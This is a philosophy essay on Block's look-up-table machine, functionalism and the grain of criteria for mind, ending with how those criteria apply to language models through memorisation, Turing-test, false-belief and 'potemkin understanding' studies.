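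Suppose Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. The original program records this once and uses the record whenever the conversation turns to him. The finished list has no such record, but the name "Herb" occurs in a vast number of separate replies.

Compilers, which translate programs into a form that a computer can run quickly, make similar changes on a small scale. None of the steps changes the program's replies, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program could have lost its mental states. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table. More cautiously, he also concludes that we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

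### Adding by rule and by table

Two-digit addition is a smaller example of the same change. One device stores the 100 sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and has a rule for carrying. To add 47 and 38, it looks up 7 + 8, writes 5 and carries 1. It then looks up 4 + 3 and adds the 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. Another device stores the answers to all 10,000 two-digit sums (counting 7 as 07). We can turn the first device into the second by having it store each answer it works out.

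| Stage | What the device has | How it answers 47 + 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 single-digit sums and the carrying rule | Works out the answer |
| Halfway | The same, and 5,000 complete answers | Retrieves the answer if it has stored it, and otherwise works it out |
| All answers stored | The same, and 10,000 complete answers | Retrieves the answer |
| Method deleted | 10,000 complete answers only | Retrieves the answer |

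The device gives the same answers at every stage. Storing them does not make it less able to add, just as most adults remember that 7 + 8 is 15 and can still work it out. The important loss comes at the last step, when we delete the rule and the 100 sums. Before that step, we could have extended the device to three-digit numbers by letting it repeat the rule for one more column, but afterwards we would have to store 990,000 new answers.

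We can also see the difference by damaging the devices. If we change the first device's entry for 7 + 8 from 15 to 14, it gets 199 sums wrong, because it uses that entry whenever 7 and 8 are, in that order, the two units digits or the two tens digits. If we change one entry in the large table, only one sum goes wrong, because each entry is just the answer to a single sum.

The example shows that a series of changes can remove something real from a program without affecting its outputs, though it cannot show that thought requires the missing part, because neither device thinks. McDermott's steps remove the record about Herb, along with everything else that the model used in more than one reply, without changing the outputs. He asks for the point at which intelligence disappears, but we do not need an exact one, because intelligence could disappear gradually, as hair does when a man goes bald.

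McDermott could reply that only the machinery disappears, and that Aunt Bertha's mental states survive as dispositions to reply. He says philosophers gave up defining mental states by behaviour because they could never finish the definitions. They could finish them for an hour-long conversation, since only a finite number of things could happen in it. But Putnam had another objection to behaviourism, that pain is a cause of the behaviour we associate with it, and a complete list of behaviour would not answer that objection. McDermott also cannot rely on each step leaving the replies unchanged, because Block denies that the same replies guarantee the same mental states.

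To find out what to print in a branch at the fourth step, we have to do the calculations the model would have done if the judge had made that remark. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless". But if the model thinks when it answers a judge, it is hard to see why it would not also think when we run the same calculations in advance. We would then be producing a vast number of episodes of thought and storing the results. McDermott's second rule excludes a table in which actors have recorded what they thought up for each conversation. It is unclear why he should accept a table that records what a model of Aunt Bertha thought up.

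This objection does not refute his more cautious conclusion. We could not tell that a machine was mindless just from learning that a tree of remarks and replies describes it. McDermott points out that any computer running for a limited time can go through only finitely many states, and that a good model of Aunt Bertha would almost certainly never repeat one. A tree would therefore describe both the model and the table. If the table has no mind and the model has one, the difference must lie in how each gets from one point in the tree to the next.

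### The functionalist's diagnosis

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think everyone who agrees with Block about the machine should explain why it is not intelligent. They reject the explanation that its responses were settled in advance. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past also settles everything people do, and a few random fluctuations would not make anyone more rational.

Their own explanation is that later thoughts have to depend on earlier ones in the right way. Suppose a brain scientist uses a probe in your brain to cause the crucial thought that lets you announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. The proof would not be a sign of your intelligence, because the thought did not develop from your earlier ones. Beliefs also have to be able to combine to cause other beliefs. The belief that the shop is shut if it is Sunday tends, together with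 the belief that it is Sunday, to cause the belief that the shop is shut. A state without this tendency would not be the belief that the shop is shut if it is Sunday.

The look-up twin's past determines which entry in its store is active at any moment, but does not affect what that entry contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the store to a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe affects what the cook does next, but not what is in the second recipe. In a person, by contrast, the content of a thought often depends on the content of many earlier thoughts.

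McDermott replies that this is only a difference of detail. When we build any computer, we settle how it will move from each possible state to the next. After that, only its current state changes, so on this description the model of Aunt Bertha is as static as the table.

The reply shows that the diagnosis must be more exact. At any moment the model is in one overall state, but that state has parts. The model may have a record that Herb is Aunt Bertha's husband, another that her nephew got lost on the way, and a goal of not embarrassing him. Each part can occur in other combinations and contributes to many answers. If we changed only the record about the nephew, the model would answer a whole range of questions differently. The table's state is only its place in a list, so it has no part that we could change with this effect, just as the table of 10,000 sums has no single entry for 7 + 8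 that it uses in every sum involving that step.

On this view, the machine lacks a mind because it lacks separate states that interact. Lewis's method of definition already seems to require such states, since it defines pain and worry as two states, one of which causes the other. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block about the machine without requiring a thinker to process information as people do. The Martians meet this condition however different their inner code is from ours, and the nation of China meets it too.

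McDermott could try to find the missing states in the table. He could collect all the places in the table at which Aunt Bertha would believe that her nephew had got lost, and say that the machine has this belief whenever it is at one of them. He could do the same for her wish not to embarrass him. The machine would then often have both the belief and the wish, and would reply as someone with both would.

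A functionalist can answer that these collections of places play no part in producing the machine's replies. The machine prints a reply because of the entry at its current place, and we can sort the places into beliefs and wishes only by asking what Aunt Bertha would think. This answer is reasonable, but the functionalist must then explain which groupings count as states, because the definition specifies only how a thinker's states must be related, not what makes something a state.

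The diagnosis also has odd consequences for machines between the model and the table. If we stop McDermott's procedure halfway, the machine prints stored replies for the first thirty minutes. It then loads the store of beliefs that matches the conversation so far and works out its remaining replies as the original model would have. On the functionalist view, it seems to start thinking only at that point, with apparent memories of a conversation during which it had no thoughts. McDermott might take this as a reason to credit it with thoughts from the beginning. But functionalists already have to accept that a newly made copy of a person could seem to remember a life it had not lived, and the halfway machine is no stranger than that.

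### What is left of the conflict

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that everyone knows, at least implicitly, that beliefs develop from earlier beliefs and from what happens to us. They conclude that the machine refutes input-output functionalism but not common-sense functionalism. Block agrees, but their condition on how beliefs develop is more informative than his remark that the machine's processing lacks "richness". The look-up machine therefore gives no reason to choose between psychologism and a functionalism that requires the right internal organisation.

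Block and the functionalists can still disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for a mind. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the nation of China has beliefs, and they explain away the opposite intuition much as Lycan did, by saying that we look at the parts and miss the whole. They set aside this intuition about a strange system while relying on another, that the look-up machine doesn't think. They can defend this because their reason for denying that the machine thinks does not apply to the nation. But that reason comes from their view of what belief is, so someone who rejects that view is left with little more than the intuition.

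The diagnosis also does not show that Block's device for calculating what your neurons would do is mindless, since that device may have many interacting states. To decide whether it has a mind, we would have to know whether states that represent neurons can stand in the causal relations that belief requires, and at what level of detail to look for those relations.

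## How much internal detail a criterion may demand

Philosophers use a criterion's "grain" to mean the level of detail at which it compares two systems. A grandmaster and a chess computer are alike at a coarse grain, since both choose moves by looking ahead, but they differ at a finer grain, since the grandmaster considers a few promising lines and the computer considers millions. A criterion for belief or intelligence has to specify which differences it ignores. If it ignores too many, it will be liberal, attributing belief or intelligence to systems that lack it, and if it ignores too few, it will be chauvinist, denying it to systems that have it.

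### Block's dilemma

If only things that process information as humans do had beliefs, Martians who wrote for our journals and traded with us would believe nothing. Functionalists find this absurd, for good reasons. We process information as we do because of one evolutionary history among many possible ones, and believing that it is raining does not seem to depend on such accidents. The Martians could also apply their own version of this rule and conclude, with as much right, that we believe nothing. And we could not be sure that our neighbours had beliefs until psychologists had checked how their minds work.

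Block agrees, and in *Troubles with Functionalism* he turns this argument against psychofunctionalists, who take the defining roles of mental states from scientific psychology. He asks us to imagine humans and Martians as if designers had made opposite choices at every point. One species is born with abilities the other has to learn, and one uses a lot of memory to save calculation while the other does the reverse. The two species still match roughly by the standards of common sense, but they behave differently in subtle psychological experiments. If mental states are the roles psychologists find in human beings, the Martians have no mental states. Block accepts that anything that shares our whole psychology shares our beliefs, but he sees no reason to think that only such things could have beliefs. He admits that on some versions of the story it might be unclear whether the Martians think,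 but he needs only one version on which they clearly do.

Functionalists therefore face a dilemma. If they take the defining roles from common sense, they attribute minds to the Martians, but also to the nation of China. If they take the roles from human psychology, they can deny a mind to a nation that copies only our common-sense organisation, but they also deny minds to the Martians.

A functionalist about belief can choose the coarse roles and accept that the nation has beliefs, even if it has no headaches. Block then needs an example that meets the coarse criterion but that even this functionalist would not credit with beliefs.

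Psychofunctionalists also have trouble saying how detailed their functional roles should be. In a footnote, Block asks whether the relevant theories should cover all mammals, all humans, or only humans capable of weltschmerz. Suppose some people keep a telephone number in mind by repeating its sound and others by picturing the digits. A theory that mentions the sounds will leave out the people who use pictures. To include every human, psychofunctionalists have to ignore some of what psychologists discover, and they then need a reason not to ignore the differences between humans and Martians too.

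### A psychology for every mind

Block leaves psychofunctionalists one reply. They could take the defining roles from a "universal psychology", a science of every creature that has a mind, instead of from human psychology. The Martians would then count as having minds because the theory would be partly about them.

The difficulty with universal psychology is deciding which creatures it should cover. If we chose them using another theory of mind, such as behaviourism, universal psychology would be no better justified than that theory. Block says that if we have to rely on behaviourism anyway, we might as well accept it.

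Or we could start with the creatures that intuitively seem to have minds and look for laws that hold for most of them. Block points out that other sciences, including genetics and linguistics, started from a rough idea of their subject. Scientists can correct such an idea later. People used to count whales as fish, but zoologists reclassified them after finding that they have more in common with cows. Psychologists might similarly find that something they first counted as having a mind does not have one.

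This method could help settle the dispute about the look-up machine, which a behaviourist would put on the list and Block would leave off. If psychologists found laws about remembering and inferring that held for humans, Martians and octopuses but not for the machine, they would have a reason to leave it off that did not depend on intuition. The behaviourist could answer that the best laws concern only how creatures respond to what happens to them. The two sides would then be disagreeing about evidence, though nobody can know in advance who would be right.

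Block is less hopeful. He thinks the theory we ended up with would depend on which creatures we happened to meet first. We might need a family of "belieflike" concepts instead of a single concept of belief, and the theory would still leave many possible creatures unclassified. He also thinks we may have no reasonable basis for deciding which systems to include. He says the problem disappears if universal psychology is possible, but we cannot yet tell whether it is.

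We could live with some of this. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive without doubting that dogs are. The greater worry is that a functionalist who appeals to universal psychology promises a definition without giving one.

### The economy of Bolivia

Functionalists also have to describe a system's inputs and outputs, and Block thinks they face the same dilemma there as with internal states.

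Psychofunctionalists often describe inputs and outputs as nerve signals, which excludes anything without nerves. Common-sense functionalists mention light reaching the eyes and movements of arms and legs, but whether or not snakes have minds, we can easily imagine limbless, snake-like creatures that do. We can also imagine creatures that communicate and move things by emitting strong magnetic fields. A functionalist could write a separate description for each species and join them with "or", but this would not explain what the creatures have in common that makes them all believers, and it would leave out any possible creature that never exists. Block adds that functionalists scoff when physicalists try to save their own theory with such a list.

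The alternative is to number the inputs and outputs without saying what they are, and to count a system as equivalent to you if its inputs, states and outputs cause one another in the same pattern as yours. Block imagines that a rich sheikh gains control of the economy of a small country, such as Bolivia. He lets money flowing in and out of the country stand for his own inputs and outputs, and economic conditions stand for his mental states. The conditions can be as peculiar as he likes, such as "the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments". If he can arrange the country's finances so that these quantities affect one another in the right pattern, then by this criterion the economy of Bolivia will have his beliefs. Block thinks that if anything is certain in this debate, it is that an economy could not have mental states, however much "powerful hobbyists" distort it.

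The economy is a better example of liberalism about belief than the nation of China. The nation controls a body that answers when you speak to it and picks up an umbrella when it rains. The economy does nothing that anyone would take to express a belief about rain, so someone can consistently attribute beliefs to the nation but not to the economy.

Block doubts that any physical description of inputs and outputs avoids both of these extremes. Suppose a fire leaves you so badly burned that you can communicate only through the electrical activity of your brain. Your audience reads a dot in Morse code when you think an exciting thought and a dash when you think a dull one. They reply by stimulating your brain so that you see long and short afterimages. Your brain is now part of your input and output devices. Functionalists say that mental states have no single physical description, because very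 different materials can play the same role. If those materials can also serve as input and output devices, then inputs and outputs have no single physical description either. Functionalists cannot instead use descriptions such as "punching the person who insulted her", because they want to define the mind without using mental terms.

Block calls this a burden-of-proof argument and does not claim it is conclusive. A functionalist could try to describe inputs and outputs in terms that are neither physical nor mental. For example, an input might be anything that varies reliably with conditions around the system, and an output anything that changes those conditions. The sheikh's economy would fail this test if its receipts had nothing to do with the weather or with what people said to it. The sheikh could make the receipts depend on cameras and microphones, and use the economy's payments to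 move a robot. But then the economy would be doing what the people of China do in Block's other example, and it would no longer be obvious that the economy had no beliefs.

Pelczar, who thinks that only a brain's inputs and outputs matter, also tries to avoid tying them to one anatomy. He picks out the parts of a brain that deal directly with its body, as a radio's antenna deals directly with its surroundings. These parts are certain neurons in us and the first and last layers in an artificial network. Pelczar explains "body" as the part of you whose changes normally give people reason to think you have a mind. This seems a sensible way to find the body of an unfamiliar creature, but it requires us to know already what counts as evidence of a mind.

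### Lewis's madman and Martian

David Lewis tried to keep the coarse roles that common sense gives to mental states while letting the fine detail vary between kinds of creature. *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* describes a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. He has no wish to avoid it. Lewis also describes a Martian whose pain has ordinary causes and effects but consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis thinks both could be in pain. But the madman feels no pain if pain is whatever plays a certain role in the individual, and identifying pain with a certain state of the human brain excludes the Martian.

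Lewis's solution is that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain *for their population*. The madman is in the state that typically plays this role in human beings, although it does not play it in him. The Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians. For Lewis, the right population should preferably include us, because the word "pain" is ours. It should also include the individual in question, preferably not as an exception, and be a natural kind, such as a species. These considerations can conflict, and then there may be no definite answer.

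Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, applies the same idea to belief. He had earlier asked how to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. He now says this would be the right question only if Karl were a unique being. If Karl is human, we also have to consider others of his kind.

This explains how an inner difference can matter among human beings without mattering between humans and Martians. But it also makes a person's mental states depend on other people. If everyone else became wired like the madman, his state would no longer typically play the role of pain, and he might stop being in pain although nothing in him had changed. Since Lewis insists that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, the madman would then also stop feeling it. This dependence on others is easier to accept for belief, because many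 philosophers already think that what we believe depends partly on the people around us.

*Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more technical problem for Lewis's kind of functionalism, though not as a reason to reject it. What is typical of a population hardly depends on any one member. Suppose that in nearly everyone state A plays the role of believing that it is raining. We can define a new state, A\*, which is state A in everyone except Jones and some unrelated state B in Jones. A\* plays the role just as typically as A does. So whenever Jones is in state B, we can count him as believing that it is raining, whatever B does in him. Repeating this would let us interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Lewis could reply that A\* is an artificial grouping of two states rather than a real state. He would then need a rule for telling real states from artificial groupings,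 but functionalists need such a rule anyway, as the sheikh's invented economic quantities show.

Lewis's appeal to populations does not settle how closely a state has to fit the common-sense role. It also does not help with a newly built machine that is the only one of its kind. We would have to judge that machine as an individual, so we would still have to decide how much internal detail matters.

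### Comparing minds coarsely and brains finely

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had been describing minds coarsely but brains finely. They were criticising the claim, known as multiple realisation, that creatures with brains as different as ours and an octopus's can share a mental state such as hunger. People and octopuses are alike in hunger only if we describe it coarsely, as something that makes an animal look for food. If we described their hunger as finely as we describe their neurons, including what each likes to eat, how it hunts and what makes it stop eating, we would find differences there too. Their brains might be alike if we described them as coarsely as we describe their hunger. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists do describe brains coarsely, giving the same names to areas in different people and even different species, although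 no two brains are exactly alike.

It is not obvious how to tell when two descriptions have the same grain. Aizawa, in *What is “the grain problem”?*, thinks the idea of grain is fairly clear for psychology, where we can narrow pain to human pain and then to the human pain that comes with migraine. He asks what the corresponding steps would be for the brain. Without an answer, the complaint that philosophers have mismatched the grains is hard to make precise.

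Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies to Bechtel and Mundale with research on the early stages of vision. He compares the physiology of different species and argues that different mechanisms converge on the same functional properties at several levels, even when the psychology is described precisely. This is the right kind of evidence, because if two animals give the same precise response to the same stimulus by different means, the match cannot be due to a vague description such as "hunger".

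Block stipulates that the Martians process information differently from us, so research on real animals cannot remove them from the argument. Still, the warning about grain helps us describe them. At a coarse grain, they remember things and draw inferences as we do, though at a finer grain they do so by different steps and behave a little differently in careful experiments. So perhaps they have beliefs, but not of exactly the same type as ours. Block's dilemma is hardest to escape if a single grain has to settle both whether something has beliefs at all and whether those beliefs are psychologically just like ours. A functionalist can use a coarse grain for the first question and a fine one for the second.

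### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated this problem in 1998 with the case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down in a notebook whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed that the museum was at that address even before he looked. This is an example of extended cognition, the idea that parts of a person's thinking can lie outside the body. The idea is unorthodox because most work in cognitive science assumes that psychological states are in the head, as Wheeler (2015) observes in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*.

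In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert objects that human memory has many detailed features that a notebook lacks. One is negative transfer, which experimenters can produce with a list of married couples. Participants first learn who is married to whom, so that when they hear "John" they can answer "Sally". The experimenters then say that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask the participants to learn the new pairs, such as John and Mary. The old pairs interfere with the new ones, so participants learn the second list much more slowly than the first, and more slowly than they would learn a list of completely new names.

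Nothing similar happens when someone writes the couples down. She hears "John, Mary", writes it on a new page, and gives the right answer the first time anyone asks, so she has no learning curve. Rupert says such differences are central to the study of memory, because psychologists investigate it largely by measuring how long people take to learn and recall things.

A defender of Otto might object that interference is a malfunction, and that we should not expect a notebook to share a brain's faults. Rupert replies by citing an effect that helps people remember. In 1969, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had some participants read sentences that linked two words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while others made up their own. When they later heard "cow", those who had made up their own sentences were better at recalling "ball". Otto's notebook would not produce this effect, because he could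 look up the sentence no matter who had composed it.

These effects are good evidence that psychologists should not study notebooks and human memories as a single kind of thing. But if negative transfer were *required* for memory, a Martian who learned the new couples as easily as the old ones would have no memories, even if she could still name every couple years later. A woman who took a drug that removed the interference would no longer have a memory, even though the drug had improved it. And a notebook would come closer to being a memory if it were harder to write a new name beside an old one. These results are absurd, so negative transfer is a feature of human memory but not a requirement for memory in general.

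Rupert can agree, because he accepts that extended cognition is possible and asks only whether it is a useful hypothesis about actual human beings. But he says that a functionalism suitable for cognitive science would have to include these effects in the role of memory. A definition of memory for all creatures based on that role would be open to Block's charge of chauvinism.

Rupert considers a broader category, "generic memory", under which you remember something if you have some sort of access to it. On that definition, he says, a man who lives in a library might remember everything in its books. The category would explain very little, because what the man can do depends on whether he can recall the information or has to go to the shelves for it.

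Mark Sprevak concludes, more radically, that functionalism is false because of what it would count as memory and belief. As *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013) reports, he imagines an alien that stores its memories as ink marks inside its body. A functionalist who wants to admit unfamiliar minds should say that this alien has memories. But Otto's notebook differs from the ink marks mainly in being outside his skin, and functionalists are supposed to care only about what something does, not where it is. Clark and Chalmers tried to limit the consequences by requiring, among other things, that Otto have his notebook with him and trust it. Sprevak thinks functionalists cannot keep such limits. Suppose an alien hatched with an encyclopaedia in ink inside its head and had not yet consulted most of it. If we said that it already believed everything in the encyclopaedia,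 we would have to say the same of someone with an unread encyclopaedia on her shelf.

The 2013 piece replies that such aliens are unlikely to evolve. That may be true, but a functionalist defining belief has to consider possible creatures as well as likely ones. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, argues instead that common-sense functionalism does not imply that minds extend beyond the body, and that Clark's argument relies on an assumption about mental kinds that common-sense functionalists deny. Rupert offers a different reason for thinking that common sense counts against treating Otto's notebook as part of his memory. We can see a notebook, but it sounds wrong to say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach". This is not decisive, because a patient awake during brain surgery could watch it on a screen and might then be looking at the cells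 that store her memory of the beach, even though it would sound odd to say so.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* gives a better reply by separating what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a belief of the human sort. A human belief may have to be related in certain ways to human consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians could have their own set of states with different relations to one another. An entry in Otto's notebook might belong to neither set, because it may not be related in the right way to his other mental states, and it isn't related to a Martian's mental states at all. Functionalists could therefore count the Martians' states as mental without counting every notebook entry as mental. They would still need to say, at a coarse grain, what makes the Martians' states psychological.

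Sprevak's argument also depends on our being as sure about the aliens' beliefs as we are about those of Block's Martians. We credit Block's Martians with beliefs because they reason and act on what they have learned. It is much less clear that an alien believes what is written on pages it has never consulted, even if they are inside its head. One could require, as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson do, that a belief be able to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. The unread pages would fail this test wherever they were. Otto's notebook would probably fail it too, since an entry affects his reasoning only after he has read it. An alien whose ink marks constantly affected its reasoning would pass, even if it showed no negative transfer.

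### Where the charge of chauvinism applies

Block's psychologism rules out some ways of producing behaviour but does not require any particular one, so the Martians are not a counterexample to it. The charge of chauvinism applies to people who demand more than these exclusions.

Many functionalists demand more, if Pelczar describes them correctly. He says they care about processing down to the level of neurons, and would deny, or at least doubt, that a robot had a mind if its artificial brain used very different algorithms from ours. They would have the same reason to doubt that the Martians have minds. A functional requirement can become a biological one if it is detailed enough. Pelczar cites a 2022 paper by Cao, according to which certain mental properties require functional features that only biological material can provide. He also reports that Block now thinks biology contributes something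 non-functional that is necessary for mental properties, or at least for consciousness. That view does not follow from the example of the look-up machine.

A doctrine that only rules out certain systems can still rule out the wrong ones. If we exclude systems that retrieve stored answers, we have to say how much retrieval is too much. People retrieve the answer to seven times eight from memory, and they greet one another with stock phrases. A machine might retrieve its replies to common remarks and work out the rest. The look-up machine is an easy case because it only retrieves, but to judge harder cases we have to know what is wrong with it.

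If the machine is mindless because it has no separate states that combine with one another, then a thinker must have such states. This requirement is very coarse, and Martians, octopuses and robots of many designs could meet it. It would be chauvinist only if something could think without such states. The obvious candidate is the table that McDermott makes from a working model of Aunt Bertha, so the charge of chauvinism cannot succeed against Block's own thesis unless that table, or something like it, thinks.

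## Applying the criteria to language models

Philosophers once had to imagine the machines on which their criteria disagreed. Researchers can now talk to language models, give them psychological tests designed for people, and examine what happens inside them. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can seem like Block's thought experiment about a look-up machine come to life.

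### Whether a model looks up its replies

A language model is a network of simple units whose connections depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. Engineers train the model by feeding it passages from an enormous collection of text and adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and nobody writes a reply to each possible conversation in advance.

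The model might still be retrieving things that people wrote for other purposes. Millière and Buckner point out that GPT-4's training text probably runs to trillions of tokens and includes the conversations of a vast number of people. Networks of this type can also learn the labels of millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random. No rule connects these examples with their labels, so the networks must have memorised them. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by the New York Times, document models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text word for word.

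Millière and Buckner say that if language models only retrieved stored answers, they would be real Blockheads, and their exam results would mean as little as those of a student who had found the answers online. They suggest treating this as a null hypothesis until the evidence rules it out. Psychologists who study animals similarly try to explain behaviour by reflexes or simple conditioning before they credit an animal with thought.

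Shieber's reasoning about storage rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at sixteen bits each. Block assumed that an interrogator could choose from 10¹⁵ sensible remarks at each turn, so a table with a single bit for each possible opening remark would need over 150 times as much storage as the model has. Each further turn would multiply the storage needed by 10¹⁵.

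A language model usually cannot store even its own training text word for word. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, which at sixteen bits each comes to just over half a bit per training token, whereas Shieber estimated that English carries about five bits of information per word. The model can memorise some passages exactly, especially if they recur, but it has to lose most of the text or compress it by storing what many passages have in common.

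This shows that models do not converse as Block's machine does, but not that they think. A program can save space with templates and tricks, as ELIZA did. Millière and Buckner conclude that models are more than Blockheads because they can combine patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce something new. Testing that claim requires problems whose answers the models cannot have memorised.

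In principle, a language model also has a look-up twin. If we fixed the model's random choices, ran it on every possible hour-long conversation and recorded its replies, we would have a table like the one McDermott made from his model of Aunt Bertha. A machine using that table would behave exactly as the language model does. A behaviourist has to say the same about both machines. A functionalist or a defender of psychologism could credit the model with thought and deny it to the twin, but only after finding something in the model that the twin lacks.

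### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the version of Turing's game in which an interrogator types to a person and a machine at the same time. Their participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific. Each interrogator had five minutes to decide which was human. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

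| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who were guessing would have identified each machine correctly in half of the games. The actual interrogators identified GPT-4.5 with its persona correctly in only 27 per cent. Turing had predicted a figure of up to 70 per cent. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators could tell some machines from people.

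However, the interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. A typical game contained only eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They most often cited the witness's writing style to justify their verdicts. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators did best when they made strange remarks or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did.

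Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than measuring intelligence directly. They add that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person to win each game. But a person who writes carefully may lose to a machine that types casually. GPT-4.5 won half as often without its persona, although its parameters were the same, and five lines about slang and punctuation are unlikely to have doubled its intelligence.

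The persona also raises Block's question of whose intelligence we are seeing. Jones and Bergen think it makes no difference whether we credit the model or the people who wrote its instructions, since engineers could train the same manner into the model. Block would have a better reason not to credit the instruction writers with the whole performance. They chose the persona's manner, as his programmers chose to imitate Aunt Bertha, but did not think of the replies.

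The experiment therefore gives little support even to a behaviourist's claim that GPT-4.5 is intelligent. The neo-Turing Test conception requires sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, and eight messages of mostly small talk are a poor sample. Failing the test is also weak evidence against intelligence, since a machine without its persona may have failed only because it sounded like a machine.

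### Stories about a misplaced book

Psychologists have more precise tests, such as the false-belief task, which requires predicting what someone who is mistaken about the facts will do. Trott and colleagues gave such a task to GPT-3 in 2022. In one story, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna then moves the book to a basket. The story ends with "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the correct next word is "box". In another version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the correct word is "basket". The researchers wrote twelve stories with sixteen versions of each. They varied which place was mentioned first and last, so the model could not succeed just by repeating the most recent one. The stories were new, so they could not have been in GPT-3's training data.

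GPT-3 gave the correct place a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5 per cent of cases, while people who did the same task were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The human figure excludes 513 of the 1,156 people recruited, who had failed a simple question about where the object was. With those people included, and counting only answers that named one of the two places, human accuracy was 73.1 per cent. Trott and colleagues reasonably think the higher figure better measures what attentive people can do. They also found that whether the character had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after accounting for GPT-3's probabilities, so word statistics, at least as GPT-3 had learnt them, did not fully explain those answers.

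The dispute over how to interpret such results has not changed since GPT-3. Trott and colleagues describe three readings. On the first, which they call the duck test, a model that behaves as if it understands beliefs has at least a weak form of that ability. After all, psychologists draw this conclusion about infants and apes from similar tests. On the second, a model cannot have the ability, perhaps because it has no body or social life, so its success shows that the test is flawed. On the third, an intermediate view, the task is a good test of people but not of models, because the two may succeed in different ways.

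The second reading makes every behavioural result irrelevant, so it needs an argument that does not depend on those results. The intermediate view is more useful because it suggests what to investigate. Trott and colleagues recommend using many different tasks. If a model treats a closed door, a blindfold and a turned head all as reasons why someone would not know that a book had moved, it is less likely to be relying on a trick that depends on particular wording. Even then, the task would show only how well the model keeps track of what characters believe, not whether it has beliefs of its own.

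### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a more exact version of the idea that a test can be valid for people but not for models. They observe that we normally judge from a few answers whether someone has grasped a concept. If a student correctly defines a haiku, we trust her to recognise one. We can do this because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in her definition and in every haiku she writes.

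To state this exactly, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f\* be the correct interpretation, and let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that:

if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Any person who gets the keystone right has understood the concept. The same may not be true of a model, because its interpretation may not belong to Fₕ. When a model gets the keystone right but misinterprets the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built.

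"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce its own and edit others. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. On average, models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They were wrong about whether something was an example in just over a quarter of cases, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

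The researchers also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, and later to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, in fewer than 2 per cent. So some models applied concepts inconsistently, while others may have interpreted them consistently but wrongly.

One can count these failures against the models without accepting psychologism. A model that recites a definition and then misapplies it is the reverse of Ryle's young chess player, who plays by the rules but cannot state them. Ryle would judge from the model's behaviour that it does not understand. The result supports Turing's view that an examiner should ask further questions, but it also shows that the examiner cannot safely rely only on questions that would expose a confused student.

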